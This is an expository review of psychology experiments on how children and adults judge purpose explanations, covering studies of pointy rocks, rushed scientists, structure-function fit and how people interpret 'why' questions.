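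A better test would use an unpredictable designer. Suppose Sally enlarges her caves for the echoes on a whim and has never acted on such a wish before or since. People should accept the echoes as an explanation as readily as ever if having a designer is what matters, but hesitate if they need a process they could expect to see again. I suspect most people would accept it, because acting on a desire is a familiar pattern even when the desire is strange. But that would show how hard it is to have a designer without also having generality.

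### The evidence for designers

Much of the evidence that links purposes with designers comes from research on children. In *Intuitions About Origins*, Kelemen and DiYanni (2005) interviewed 55 children at two London schools, one group aged six and seven and the other nine and ten. They asked about animals, rivers and mountains, storms and floods, and artifacts. The children first answered open questions, such as why the first ever thunderstorm occurred. They then chose which of two answers they thought was better. For the thunderstorm, the mechanism answer was that cold and warm air had rubbed together in the clouds, and the purpose answer was that the storm gave the earth water so that everything would grow. Last, the children said whether someone or something had made the first thunderstorm occur or whether it "just happened".

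Children who gave more purpose answers about nature were also more likely to say that someone had made natural things. The correlation was about 0.3, whether children offered the purposes themselves or picked them from a pair, and it fell only slightly when Kelemen and DiYanni controlled for age. A correlation of this size is modest and leaves more than 90% of the variation unexplained.

On another of their measures, children who mentioned God or another agent without prompting were no more likely than the rest to give purpose answers. Kelemen and DiYanni suggest that speakers leave the designer unstated because it seems obvious. Children's answers about hats make this plausible. Of those who picked the purpose answer for the first hat, 90% also agreed that someone had made it, yet only 18% of them had mentioned both a maker and a purpose in their own words. But if children routinely leave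 out designers they believe in, their silence about a designer of thunderstorms isn't evidence either way.

The averages suggest that purposes and designers can come apart. For rivers and mountains, the children picked the purpose answer 55% of the time but said that someone had made the thing only 42% of the time. So in at least 13% of cases, a child preferred a purpose without believing in a designer. For animals it was the other way round, with 45% picking the purpose and 66% naming a designer. Many of these children evidently thought that somebody had made the first bird or monkey but still preferred a mechanism answer. (They had to choose one answer, so they may have accepted both.)

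Even a much stronger correlation wouldn't show that children require a designer. A child who thinks that God made mountains to give animals somewhere to live also thinks that this purpose helped cause the mountains. Such a child meets Wright's condition as well as the designer account's. Most six-year-olds know little about natural selection, so a creator may be the only way they can think of for a purpose to cause anything in nature. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld accordingly cite the study as evidence that people tie purpose explanations to causes, not to designers in particular. (They describe the children as believing that "someone or something" created the thing, but Kelemen and DiYanni counted only an intelligent agent as a designer.)

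Adults know about other processes but may still have a sense of design that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen (2015), in *The divided mind of a disbeliever*, looked for this sense in people who don't believe in God. They showed participants pictures of natural things, such as giraffes, mountains and hurricanes, and asked whether "any being purposefully made the thing in the picture". Some had to answer within 865 milliseconds, while others had no time limit.

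Being rushed made people in three groups say yes more often. Non-religious North Americans said yes to 22% of the natural things when they had time and 38% when they were rushed. The figures were 3% and 16% for members of North American atheist organisations, and 12% and 22% for non-religious Finns. Rushed participants weren't just pressing "yes" at random. When Järnefelt and colleagues asked other non-religious people whether a *human* had made the same things, the average rate of yes answers was no higher than 9% in any group, rushed or not.

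The faint idea of a maker that seems to come easily even to some atheists probably doesn't explain why 94% of students accepted a purpose for the lemurs' eyes. Belief in a maker seems too uncommon for that. Lombrozo and Carey's participants filled in a questionnaire without a time limit, and non-religious people who had time to think rarely said that a being had made natural things. Even the religious participants in the North American study, when not rushed, said so only 64% of the time. The comparison is rough, because Lombrozo and Carey don't report their students' religious beliefs and the two studies asked different questions.

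The designer people have in mind need not be God. In all three of Järnefelt and colleagues' groups, people who agreed with statements like "Nature is a powerful being" were more likely to see natural things as purposefully made. This is a more serious problem for the lemur experiment, because many adults misread natural selection as Nature's helpful response to what animals need. In the first of the three studies, people who agreed that Nature responds to animals' needs tended to score worse on a test of natural selection (a correlation of −0.40). Kelemen (2012) points out that such misunderstandings often persist after teaching, and that many of them centre on the belief that organisms have their traits because those traits help them survive.

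A student might therefore have accepted the purpose explanation of the lemurs' eyes while thinking something like "they needed big eyes, so they got them". Lombrozo and Carey acknowledge that people may have thought of natural selection as an intentional process. The story explained how lemurs with bigger eyes left more offspring, and 94% of participants accepted that as an explanation too, but people can accept the right mechanism and still imagine that Nature intended the result.

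However, people can wrongly think that a trait arose because an animal needed it without thinking that anybody intended it. In *Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013), ojalehto, Waxman and Medin question whether purpose talk about nature expresses a belief in design. They point out that infants already distinguish natural things from artifacts, so it would be strange for school-age children to confuse the two. They suggest that such talk may instead reflect how people think about relationships in nature. A child who says that storms give the earth water so that everything will grow may mainly be noticing that plants depend on rain.

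People often use artifacts for something other than their intended purpose, which gives another way to see how much designers matter. Kelemen (1999) found that both children and adults mostly take an object's function to be whatever somebody designed it to do. This finding fits the designer account, but it also fits Wright's condition, which gives the same answer in ordinary cases. If a person uses a teapot as a vase, it can hold flowers because of its shape, but holding flowers had no part in giving it that shape, whereas pouring tea did, through the designer's plans.

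The two accounts would disagree about an object that stays in production because of an unintended use. Suppose a company designs a wire brush for cleaning tobacco pipes. Smokers stop buying it, but children start using it for craft projects, and the company keeps making it because it still sells. People who care most about the designer should say the brush is for cleaning pipes. Those who care about what keeps it in production should be willing to say it is for crafts, at least once they know its history.

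### How much does a designer add?

These adults didn't need a designer to accept a purpose explanation. Most accepted purposes for naturally selected traits, and after reading a few similar stories, most also accepted purposes that Fred and Carl knew nothing about. The main reason for doubt is that some participants may have pictured Nature as a designer but had no way to say so. Adding "because Nature wanted them to catch more bugs" to the list of answers would be a simple way to test this. If most people who accept the purpose explanation reject that answer, we could be confident that they don't need a designer.

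A designer clearly helps when the alternative is a strange process like Sally's, but it is harder to show that a designer adds anything beyond a familiar pattern. The only closely matched comparison is between breeding, which has a designer, and natural selection, which doesn't. People accepted purposes at high rates for both, so a designer can't have been essential. Those who accepted them also found them no more satisfying for breeding (4.64) than for natural selection (5.18), and the difference was not significant. With 18 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

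All of this depends on people knowing of a process other than design that can give things a purpose. These participants were mostly students who had presumably learned about evolution at school. Lombrozo and Carey note that before Darwin, people had good explanations for very few processes in which an unintended effect shapes the thing that produces it. They suggest that education may be the only way most people come to accept purposes without designers. Young children, and adults who have never heard of natural selection, may in practice need to assume a designer because they can think of no other way a purpose could cause a trait.

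## Do people accept purpose explanations when the function caused nothing?

Lombrozo and Carey told their participants how each feature came about. Outside experiments, people usually judge purpose explanations without that information, and they sometimes accept one for a rock or the sun, which neither natural selection nor any engineer produced. If they do so while believing that the purpose caused nothing, Wright's condition does not correctly describe how people judge these explanations.

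### Children and pointy rocks

Kelemen calls young children's thinking "promiscuous teleology", meaning that they assume almost everything exists for a purpose until they learn otherwise. Keil's rival view, "selective teleology", is that from early on children attribute purposes only to artifacts and the parts of living things.

*Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (Kelemen, 1999) describes two earlier experiments with preschoolers and adults. In one, participants said what various things were "for", and could answer that a thing wasn't for anything. Adults gave purposes to artifacts and body parts, while preschoolers gave them to nearly everything, including mountain peaks ("to climb") and lions ("for walking"). The children might only have been listing things that lions do, so the other experiment asked participants whether a tiger, for example, is "made for something", such as walking and being seen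 at a zoo, or whether those are "just things it can do". Children said that things of all kinds were made for something.

The pointy-rock experiment had 48 children from an inner-city elementary school and 16 undergraduates. They saw pictures of prehistoric animals and of four nonliving things found nearby: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune and a green stone. For each thing, they chose between an answer about a physical process and one about a purpose, picking the one that made more sense to them. Kelemen then repeated the experiment with new participants, who first heard a simple account of how water vapour forms clouds and were asked to think like scientists.

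| Nonliving things only | First grade | Second grade | Fourth grade | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the purpose | 71% | 75% | 57% | 11% |
| Chose the purpose after the cloud lesson | 68% | 72% | 44% | 11% |
| People who chose the purpose for three or four of the four things (no lesson) | 11 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Guessing would produce three or four purpose choices about 31% of the time, so the first and second graders had a real preference. The cloud lesson made no statistically significant difference. Kelemen takes this as evidence that the children weren't treating the task as a storytelling game, since the lesson had made clear that the questions were about science.

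The physical explanation for the rock's shape was rather poor. "Bits of stuff" that pile up for a long time could form any shape, so a child would learn little from it about why the rock was pointy instead of flat.

Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise (2018), in *Young children's learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations*, tested 60 even younger children, aged four and five, who didn't show the same preference. The children looked at a picture book about a planet called Bizorm. A third heard purpose explanations (caves there are dark so that animals can hide in them), a third heard mechanism explanations (the caves have no holes for light to shine through), and a third heard no explanation. All the children then explained new pictures, including things that weren't in the book, such as a volcano.

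The children learned both kinds of explanation and extended them to new things equally well. If purposes were a strong default, purpose explanations should have been easier to learn. When the children had to choose between the two kinds for the new things, they picked the purpose only 48% of the time. That figure may be misleading, because the choice came right after the child's own answer, and some children may have taken a second question to mean their first answer was wrong. Still, anyone who holds that purposes are the default has to explain why four-year-olds would show a weaker preference for them than second graders.

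### Adults in a hurry

Educated adults might still have the childhood tendency and be suppressing it. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The Human Function Compunction*, reasoned that suppression takes time, so they asked undergraduates to judge one-sentence explanations as correct or incorrect with a short time limit, a moderate one or none. Students who had to answer quickly accepted more purposes that science doesn't support, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". But they still rejected some false purposes, such as the claim that cars have horns to illuminate dark roads.

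Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, gave the same sort of task to physical scientists, who should be better at rejecting unsupported purpose explanations. According to *the natural design default* (2013), an article in Boston University's magazine *Bostonia*, there were 80 scientists, from research universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT. Some had no time limit and others had 3.2 seconds per sentence. The rushed scientists accepted more unsupported purpose explanations, as the students had. Across the study, people who agreed that "Nature is a powerful being" also tended to accept more of them.

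In a follow-up, humanities academics also accepted more purpose explanations under time pressure, but no more than the physical scientists did, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. This is surprising because if people reject a purpose by knowing the physical causes, physicists should do better on these sentences than historians. Perhaps the sentences required only school science, or perhaps long education teaches people to be cautious about statements that sound right, whatever the subject.

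Liquin and Lombrozo (2018), in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, repeated the experiment with 171 American adults recruited online. Each person judged whether 100 sentences were true or false, and 30 of the sentences gave unsupported purposes. One group had 4.2 seconds per sentence, a little longer than the scientists had, and the other had no time limit.

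Participants accepted 52% of the unsupported purposes overall, close to the 47% that Kelemen, Rottman and Seston had found among members of the public. Time pressure again increased the odds of acceptance, by a factor of about 1.7. However, it also raised the error rate on the other 70 sentences from 10% to 20%, and Liquin and Lombrozo found no sign that it affected the unsupported purposes more than the rest.

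This weakens the argument that time pressure reveals a hidden preference for purposes. The earlier study had excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of the ordinary sentences wrong. That is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it also limits how much time pressure can appear to affect those sentences, which makes its effect on purposes look more special by comparison. But Liquin and Lombrozo gave less practice and no breaks, and online workers may hurry even without a time limit, so their result casts doubt on the special effect without disproving it.

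The 11% from the pointy-rock experiment measures how often adults preferred a purpose to a physical process, but nobody asked them whether they thought the purpose was false. When adults judged purposes on their own, they accepted 52% of the unsupported ones. The two experiments used different sentences and different kinds of people, so the gap could have other causes, but we would expect it if many adults prefer the mechanism and would accept the purpose too.

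### Adults who lose what they know

Lombrozo and Zaitchik (2006), in *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease*, looked for the childhood tendency in people with Alzheimer's disease. Lombrozo suspected that a preference for purposes lasts for life and that knowledge of things like gravity and plate tectonics only hides it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist*. If so, dementia should reveal the preference by weakening that knowledge. Lombrozo and Zaitchik, working with Kelemen, found that the patients preferred purpose explanations much more broadly than healthy adults did.

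This result fits the idea that purpose explanations are a default better than the time-pressure results do, because the patients weren't simply rushing. But dementia also makes it harder to keep two answers in mind and compare them. A patient who no longer understands an explanation involving condensation may choose "so that plants have water" because it is the only answer that still makes sense. That would show that purpose explanations are useful to people who don't understand the mechanism, which is a weaker claim than that everyone else is suppressing a preference for them.

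### Default, hidden cause or relationship?

If a preference for purpose explanations is a default that education suppresses, adults with little schooling should accept them widely. Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, tested Romani adults in Romania to see whether people become more selective about these explanations because they grow up or because they learn science. Schooling seems to matter. Liquin and Lombrozo cite this study and one of Quechua speakers in Peru as evidence that unsupported purpose explanations are common among adults without a Western education.

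How readily people accept purpose explanations also varies with religion and culture. Lombrozo and colleagues cite a finding that secular Israeli six-year-olds preferred purpose explanations less, and for fewer kinds of thing, than Orthodox Israeli children did. Rottman and colleagues (2017) gave the time-pressure task to adults in China, whose religious and philosophical traditions are very different from those of the United States. When rushed, these adults made the same sort of error, although the overall tendency may be weaker in a more secular society. These results make it unlikely that the tendency comes from one religious tradition, but they don't show what people who accept a purpose believe about its causes.

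Kelemen's explanation of why people think of purposes so easily gives purpose explanations a causal basis. Babies understand early that people act for goals and use objects to reach them. A child who doesn't know where rocks come from might extend this to rocks and assume that some agent made them for a reason. Such a child might think that a river too dirty to drink from is "broken", as a refrigerator can be. Kelemen also considers a weaker version, in which children use artifacts as a model when they need an explanation but don't otherwise think of rocks as designed.

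The stronger version would save Wright's condition, since someone who thinks that a maker, or Nature, heats the sun for the sake of life is wrong about astronomy but applies the condition correctly. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld interpret adults' answers this way, citing a link with belief in something like Gaia, a living Earth that looks after its inhabitants. Liquin and Lombrozo's data also fit this interpretation. The odds of accepting an unsupported purpose were about 1.5 times as high for each extra point of agreement, on a five-point scale, that "Nature is a powerful being", and about 1.2 times as high for each extra point of agreement that God designed the traits of living things.

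People can also accept many of the sentences about living things without assuming a hidden designer. One example is that earthworms tunnel underground to aerate the soil. Tunneling did evolve to serve functions such as finding food and avoiding the sun, so someone who accepts the sentence may just have guessed the wrong function. Fourteen of Liquin and Lombrozo's 30 unsupported purposes were biological. The sun and the rocks are harder cases for Wright's condition, because no function shaped them.

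For those cases, a link with beliefs about Nature isn't enough to show that people think the function was a cause. People who like the idea of a powerful Nature may also like purpose explanations without basing one on the other. Inferring a hidden belief in a cause from someone's acceptance of the purpose explanation would be circular. Researchers could instead use Lombrozo and Carey's counterfactual question, asking people who accept the sentence about the sun whether the sun would still radiate heat if warmth did nothing for life. Anyone who says yes has accepted a purpose explanation even though, by their own account, the purpose has no effect on whether the sun radiates heat.

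That answer would be unsurprising on ojalehto, Waxman and Medin's relational reading, in which purpose talk about nature describes how things depend on one another. A person who agrees that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life would then mean something like "living things need the sun's heat", which is true and involves no claim about why the sun is hot. Wright's condition wouldn't apply, since the person isn't giving a causal explanation.

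Some of Kelemen's results fit this reading. Half of the purposes she offered benefited the thing itself (the rocks were pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on them and smash them), and half benefited something else (the rocks were pointy so that itchy animals could scratch themselves). Fourth graders chose the purpose for nonliving things 69% of the time when it benefited something else and 44% when it benefited the thing itself. Kelemen suggests that the children may have picked up popular ideas about ecology. The Quechua speakers also gave more purpose explanations about ecological relationships than Americans did.

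First graders had the opposite pattern, at 63% and 78%. The relational reading suits older children better, because a rock protecting itself from being sat on is barely an ecological relationship. The reading also doesn't easily explain the preschoolers who said that a tiger is *made* for walking when they could have said that walking is just something it does.

### Does a good fit stand in for a history?

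Liquin and Lombrozo propose that people often judge a purpose explanation by how well the thing suits the purpose, which they call structure-function fit. "Thick fur is for warmth" sounds right and "thick fur is for smelling" doesn't, because thick fur keeps an animal warm but doesn't help it detect smells. Fit is a useful cue because a close fit is rarely an accident. Wings, for example, are good for flying because selection favoured wings that flew well. But the cue can mislead, as when noses are good at holding up glasses because people shaped glasses to fit noses.

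If people can judge a purpose by its fit, they shouldn't need to know much about the mechanism. Liquin and Lombrozo tested this in several experiments on invented animals, such as yugrens, which have large paws. In the first, 201 adults each rated one explanation that described natural selection in low, medium or high detail. Some versions also said that large paws are better for balancing on rocky ground. People found more detailed explanations more satisfying when the function was left out, but detail made no significant difference when it was included. People also rated explanations with a function higher overall, so those ratings may have been too high for extra detail to raise them further.

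The second experiment avoided that problem. 178 adults each rated their preference between a more detailed explanation and a less detailed one, from −3 (strongly preferring less detail) to 3 (strongly preferring more). Naming a function in both explanations reduced the preference for detail by 1.8 points. Adding a sentence that wasn't about a function had no significant effect, so the extra text didn't cause the reduction. Saying only that the trait "serves an important function" had a smaller effect than naming the function.

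An evolutionary explanation that mentions a function already implies much of the mechanism, which could be why people stopped caring about the detail. Liquin and Lombrozo therefore ran another version in which the mechanism was a gene and the proteins it affects, which the function implies nothing about. People were still happy with an explanation that contained both a purpose and a mechanism, but they preferred the more detailed genetic explanation by only 0.02 points when it came with a function, compared with 0.92 points when it came without one.

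These experiments show that functions matter, but not that people judge how well a trait fits its function. In the third experiment, which had 161 adults, those whose explanations included a function also rated this fit. Some pairs matched well (thick fur for keeping warm) and others poorly (thick fur for spotting prey in dim light). People preferred explanations whose traits and functions they thought matched better. Their ratings of fit predicted their preferences better than their ratings of how good the trait or function was, or of how important the function was for survival, mating or reproduction.

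However, the fit ratings might result from liking the explanation, and the fourth experiment makes this possibility harder to dismiss. In it, 141 adults read about meaningless traits, such as an animal's "dorastic mintels" for blending in with its surroundings. Nobody could tell how well a dorastic mintel suits camouflage, yet people who gave higher fit ratings still preferred the explanation. Liquin and Lombrozo think that people each imagined their own suitable body part. That is plausible, but we would see the same result if people decided whether they liked an explanation and then rated the fit to match.

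Their best reply comes from the time-pressure experiment, in which participants rated fit after judging the sentences. Hurrying changed which sentences people accepted but not their later fit ratings, so the ratings weren't simply copies of the earlier answers. People can also see a good fit in a backwards explanation. They rated the fit between particle collisions and chemical reactions at 5.97 out of 7 on average, although particles don't collide *in order to* produce reactions.

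In that experiment, fit strongly predicted which unsupported purposes people accepted. Each extra point of fit multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 for rushed participants and 2.1 for those with no time limit. Liquin and Lombrozo describe these as increases of 163% and 206% in probability, which misreads their coefficients. They found no evidence that fit mattered more for living things than for nonliving natural things.

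### What is left of the causal condition?

Liquin and Lombrozo found that fit predicted acceptance better when people weren't rushed. This doesn't support the idea that people use fit when they have to answer quickly and check the causal history when they have time to think. Rushed answers contain more random errors, which could hide a strong reliance on fit, but there is no sign that extra time by itself made people switch to a different standard.

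Whether people accept a purpose explanation seems to depend more on what they know about the thing's history than on how long they have to answer. Large caves suit echoes equally well in all of Lombrozo and Carey's stories, but few participants accepted the echoes as an explanation when they knew that the enlargement was an accident. Participants in the time-pressure experiments weren't told the history, so they had to recall it or go by how apt the purpose sounded. Kelemen's cloud lesson didn't supply the relevant history either, since knowing how clouds form doesn't tell a child how a rock became pointy.

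On this account, most people apply Wright's condition when they know how something came about. When they don't know, they use fit to guess whether the condition is met. People who accept a purpose for the sun may therefore agree, if asked, that a purpose explanation requires the purpose to have made a difference, even though they haven't checked whether it did.

No experiment here varied fit and history together, so the account still needs a direct test. Researchers could tell half the participants how the sun produces heat, then ask everyone about well-fitting and badly fitting purposes. If fit is only a stand-in for history, that explanation should sharply reduce acceptance of the well-fitting purposes. If acceptance stays near half, many people either believe in a cause that the physics leaves out or don't mean the purpose as a causal explanation.

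## Does "why" ask what something is for or how it came about?

People who take a "why" question to be about purpose can accept a purpose explanation without thinking that the purpose caused anything. In *Why Things Happen*, Kelemen, Callanan and colleagues (2005) collected questions that preschoolers had asked at home, including "Why do trees have leaves?" An adult might take this to mean "How did the leaves get there?" and talk about buds and growth, or take it to mean "What are the leaves for?" and talk about catching sunlight. Both readings are reasonable because "why" can mean either. Some other questions, such as "What are seatbelts for?" and "How does the radio work?", don't have this ambiguity.

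The implicit question is the more specific question that a listener hears in an ambiguous "why?". If the answers about buds and sunlight address different implicit questions, a person can accept both. Someone who picks the answer about sunlight may only have been wondering what leaves do, and may think the answer about buds is just as true.

### What do adults hear?

Joo, Yousif and Keil, in *Implicit questions shape information preferences* (2020), ran three preregistered online experiments with 100 adults each. They adapted their examples from Kelemen's pointy-rock studies and added artifacts, such as a baking tool full of holes. In the first experiment, participants read a why-question, such as "Why does the mononykus (a small dinosaur) have such a long tail?" They then said whether the person asking really wanted to know how the tail became long or what its purpose was. In the third experiment,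 new participants saw only the two specific questions and picked the one they would rather have answered.

| | Animals | Artifacts | Non-living natural things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard "why" as a purpose question | 86% | 95% | 13% |
| Would rather have the purpose question answered | 75% | 92% | 20% |

(Joo and colleagues write at one point that people expected purpose questions more for animals than for artifacts, but their averages show the opposite.)

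So people don't treat "why" as ambiguous, even though it is. They take it to ask what a dinosaur's tail is for, but how a rock came about. Their preferences follow the same pattern, with purpose explanations preferred for animals and artifacts and mechanism explanations for rocks. Joo and colleagues suggest that these preferences may begin before anyone has offered an explanation. For a child seeing a microwave for the first time, learning what it is for is more useful than learning how it works inside, and she may welcome the purpose for that reason alone.

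But the implicit question could also follow from what people already believe about the thing. An adult who believes that rocks have no purpose has good reason to assume that other adults aren't asking for one, and little reason to want the purpose question answered. The experiments don't show whether the belief or the implicit question comes first, because they compared different kinds of things and never changed what people believed about the same thing.

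In the second experiment, participants read an answer, such as "The rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them and smash them", and wrote a question that might have led to it, without using the word "why". Joo and colleagues classified questions with words like "purpose", "for" and "function" as purpose questions, and those with words like "how", "cause" and "made" as how questions. Participants wrote more purpose questions for purpose answers and more how questions for mechanism answers, for all three kinds of thing.

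The match was looser than the percentages from the multiple-choice experiments might suggest. Each participant read six purpose answers and six mechanism answers. After the purpose answers, they wrote on average only 1.42 more purpose questions than how questions, out of a possible six. After the mechanism answers, they wrote 1.74 more how questions than purpose questions. Many of their questions must therefore have been of the other kind or neither. The keywords may partly explain this, since a question like "What does the tail do?" contains none of them.

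Even a loose match could help explain why adults accept unsupported purposes. In the time-pressure experiments, participants judged sentences, such as the one about the sun radiating heat because warmth nurtures life, without being asked a why-question. If that sentence makes a reader think of the question "What is the sun's heat good for?", the reader may accept it as an answer without considering why the sun is hot.

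### Does hearing one question rule out the other answer?

Joo and colleagues made participants choose between the two questions, so participants couldn't indicate that the asker would welcome either answer. Lombrozo and Carey's stories are more informative here because participants could accept as many answers as they liked. Most accepted both explanations when somebody had designed the feature. Many of those features belonged to artifacts such as hats and spades, yet adults nearly always interpret "why" questions about such artifacts as asking about purpose.

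Few of those participants accepted the true but irrelevant answer, so they were taking the question into account. The implicit question therefore seems to be the one people think the asker most wants answered, though they still count an answer to the other question as a proper reply to "why?".

An interest in purposes doesn't explain which purposes these students accepted, though. They accepted the answer about echoes far less often in the accident story than in the design story, even though it gives a visitor just as much information about what large caves do for the park. If people accept a purpose answer because it gives them useful information, the students should have accepted this one about equally often in both stories.

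Joo and colleagues suggest in reply that adults are drawn to information about purposes, especially when they have to answer quickly, but can set that preference aside when they think carefully about whether a purpose really explains something. Students with a story in front of them and no time limit would be well placed to do this. That is reasonable, but it means that an implicit question about purpose isn't enough to make people accept a purpose as an explanation, and that people also consider a thing's history when they know it.

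A simple experiment could vary the question while keeping the history the same. Three groups could read the story in which Sally doesn't know about the echoes, and each could judge the usual answers to a different question: "Why are Sally's caves large?", "What are Sally's large caves good for?", or "How did Sally's caves come to be large?" If the half who rejected the echo explanation did so because they took "why" to mean "how", acceptance should be much higher in the group asked what the caves are good for. But that result should be interpreted cautiously, because a person can say that the caves are good for echoes without thinking that the echoes explain their size.

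### Purpose answers that don't claim a cause

In experiments with 880 participants, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2022), in *Understanding "Why"*, found that people endorse purpose answers that plainly aren't causal when those answers address a relevant implicit question about purpose. They conclude that people can endorse a purpose answer without endorsing it as an explanation.

Cummins's example of a fallen stone that serves as a sundial helps to show the difference. A visitor who asks why the stone is there and hears that it tells the time learns something worth knowing, even if nobody thinks the stone is there *because* it tells the time.

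This is consistent with how few people accepted the echoes in the accident story. "Because larger caves produce audible echoes" appears to give a cause, so a reader who knows that the enlargement was an accident can reject it as false. An answer that explicitly rules out any causal role can't be false for lack of one, so the reader can only judge whether it tells the asker something relevant.

The finding is another reason not to infer from someone's acceptance of a purpose for the sun that they believe in a purposeful Nature or any other hidden cause. The experiments show that people *can* approve of a purpose without making a causal claim, but not that they usually do. We need other evidence to find out when they do.

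Joo, Yousif and Knobe, in *Teleology beyond explanation*, tested the two judgements separately. Each participant read about an artifact whose use had changed. In one story, somebody made metal tubes as straws, but everyone in the town later agreed to use them only as wind chimes. Others read the reverse, in which wind chimes became straws. Some of the 800 participants rated whether the tubes "are for" making music when the wind blows. The rest were told that someone was wondering what explains the tubes' features, and rated whether the tubes are the way they are *so that* they can make music. The scale ran from 0 (complete disagreement) to 7.

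| Average rating across all the artifacts | Original purpose | New purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The object is for this | 3.88 | 4.36 |
| The object is the way it is so that it can do this | 4.92 | 3.09 |

People slightly favoured the new purpose when judging what the object was for, but favoured the original one by a wide margin when judging what explained its features. So a purpose that people adopt later can answer "What is it for?" without explaining much about the object, while the purpose that guided its design still counts as an explanation. Wright's condition predicts the result for the judgement about explanation, since the town's decision came too late to shape the tubes.

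The separation isn't complete, because an average of 3.09 is not far below the midpoint of 3.5, although Joo and colleagues write that participants understood that "only" a designed purpose could explain an artifact's features. The ratings were spread out enough that a fair number of people probably agreed, at least slightly, that the tubes are the way they are so that they can make music. These people may have meant only that the tubes' shape makes them suitable as wind chimes.

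The paper's last experiment complicates that suggestion. How well an object's structure suited a function did not affect whether people thought the object was *for* that function. Yet in Liquin and Lombrozo's experiments, structure-function fit strongly predicted which unsupported purposes people accepted. If people had approved of those sentences only as statements of what things are for, it would be odd for fit to matter so much. The comparison is rough, because one experiment was about artifacts and the other about natural things, but it gives some reason to think people were judging the sentences as explanations.

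### The contrast behind the question

Besides asking what something is for or how it came about, "why?" can ask why one thing is the case instead of another. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses the example of Willie Sutton, a bank robber who, when asked why he robbed banks, famously answered, "because that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of not robbing them, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places. Besch and Gerstenberg call the unstated alternative the "foil" of the question.

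Researchers gave about 200 people 15 short scenes to find out how listeners work out the foil, the alternative that a why-question contrasts with what happened. In one scene, two people are in a hot room and one of them opens a window. One group saw the question "why?" and chose what the asker had in mind: why this person and not the other, why open the window instead of leaving it shut, or why not turn on the air conditioning. Three other groups judged the alternatives without seeing the question: one group chose which was most likely to happen next, another which was most similar to what had happened, and the last which could have happened instead.

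The judgements about what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlations were 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. Listeners therefore seem to take account of what did happen, and then think about which alternative would make it surprising. (Part of the advantage may come from the wording, since the options for the foil also used "instead".)

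Which answer is useful to a child asking about leaves depends on the contrast the child has in mind. A child who points at a leafy tree beside a bare one probably wants to know what happened to the bare one. Saying that leaves catch sunlight wouldn't help, because they would do that for both trees. But that answer may satisfy a child who wonders why trees have leaves at all.

Rose and Nichols, in *Explanation by essence*, found a very large effect of this kind while testing a different idea. They asked 153 adults to explain, in their own words, differences between animals. Half read about siblings, for example that some heron chicks have larger beaks than others in the same brood. The other half read about species, for example that herons have larger beaks than robins. Two researchers coded whether each answer mentioned a purpose, an underlying cause such as genes, both or neither.

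When the question compared siblings, 62% of answers gave only a cause and 3% gave only a purpose. When it compared herons with robins, 79% gave only a purpose and 1% gave only a cause. People clearly knew that genes affect beaks, but they rarely gave genes as the only explanation for the difference between species.

Rose and Nichols conclude that people think a species has a purpose, and that this purpose is part of what makes it the species it is. They contrast this with the standard view, on which people think a hidden cause, such as heron DNA, makes a heron a heron. They argue that if the standard view were right, a question comparing species should make people think of DNA.

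A simpler explanation of the results is that people mention whatever tells the asker something new about the contrast. Chicks in the same nest need their beaks for the same things, so a purpose can't easily explain why one beak is larger. Herons and robins eat different food, so a purpose can explain that difference. Genes differ in both cases, but anyone who knows that herons and robins are different species can already guess that their genes differ. Rose and Nichols similarly note that bird DNA explains little to people who don't know much molecular genetics. This explanation assumes only that people think the beak has a purpose, not that they think herons as a whole have one.

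The answers also fit the distinction between explaining one animal and explaining a species, from Cummins's argument about natural selection. People who had never thought about it still gave purposes when explaining differences between species, which selection could have helped produce, but rarely when explaining differences between siblings.

The wording of the question also matters. Rose and Nichols asked what *explains* the difference, and people offered purposes without being shown any. In another of their experiments, 150 people said what explains why things like bees and can openers have their most important features, and 79% of the answers for each kind gave only a purpose. So for the parts of animals and artifacts, people offer purposes as explanations, not just as welcome extra information.

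People rarely offered both explanations at once. Nobody did so in the experiment with bees and can openers, and 80% of the answers about differences between species gave only one kind, so at most 20% could have combined them. One person who combined them called polar bears' white fur "a genetic adaptation to their environment" and then described how it camouflages them. As with the narps, people who leave out the genes may still accept them as part of the explanation. The omissions suggest that people usually stop once they have answered the question they heard, so open answers will tend to underestimate how many would accept both.

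### What do parents answer?

Kelemen and colleagues found that parents mostly don't answer their children's questions about animals and artifacts with purposes. We would expect them to if adults hear "why" as a purpose question when it is about these things. The study followed 48 families of Mexican descent in California, each with a child between three and five. Half of the mothers had finished high school. Over two weeks, researchers phoned the mothers every few days and asked what questions their child had asked and how they had answered.

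The mothers reported 590 questions. Among those that had a clear topic and called for an explanation, 87% were ambiguous between cause and purpose. Only seven questions asked plainly what something was for, and all seven got a purpose answer. The ambiguous questions got these answers:

| Topic of the ambiguous question | Answers that gave a cause | Answers that gave a purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Living things | 68% | 20% |
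| Artifacts | 57% | 18% |
| Non-living natural things | 55% | 31% |
| People's behaviour | 59% | 26% |

The mothers' schooling made no significant difference to their answers. The mothers gave more causes than purposes even for rain and nightfall, so there is little evidence that these children could have learned to see purposes everywhere by listening to them.

These mothers and Joo's participants differed partly because they were asked different kinds of questions. Joo and colleagues asked about lasting features, such as a long tail or a set of holes, which might have a function. The children also asked about events. "Why did the lady faint?" is about a living thing, but hardly anyone would think the speaker wants to know what fainting is for. Kelemen and colleagues counted a question as ambiguous whenever a purpose answer made sense, even if adults wouldn't normally expect one. For example,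 they counted "Why did she die?" because someone could answer that she died to join her sister in heaven.

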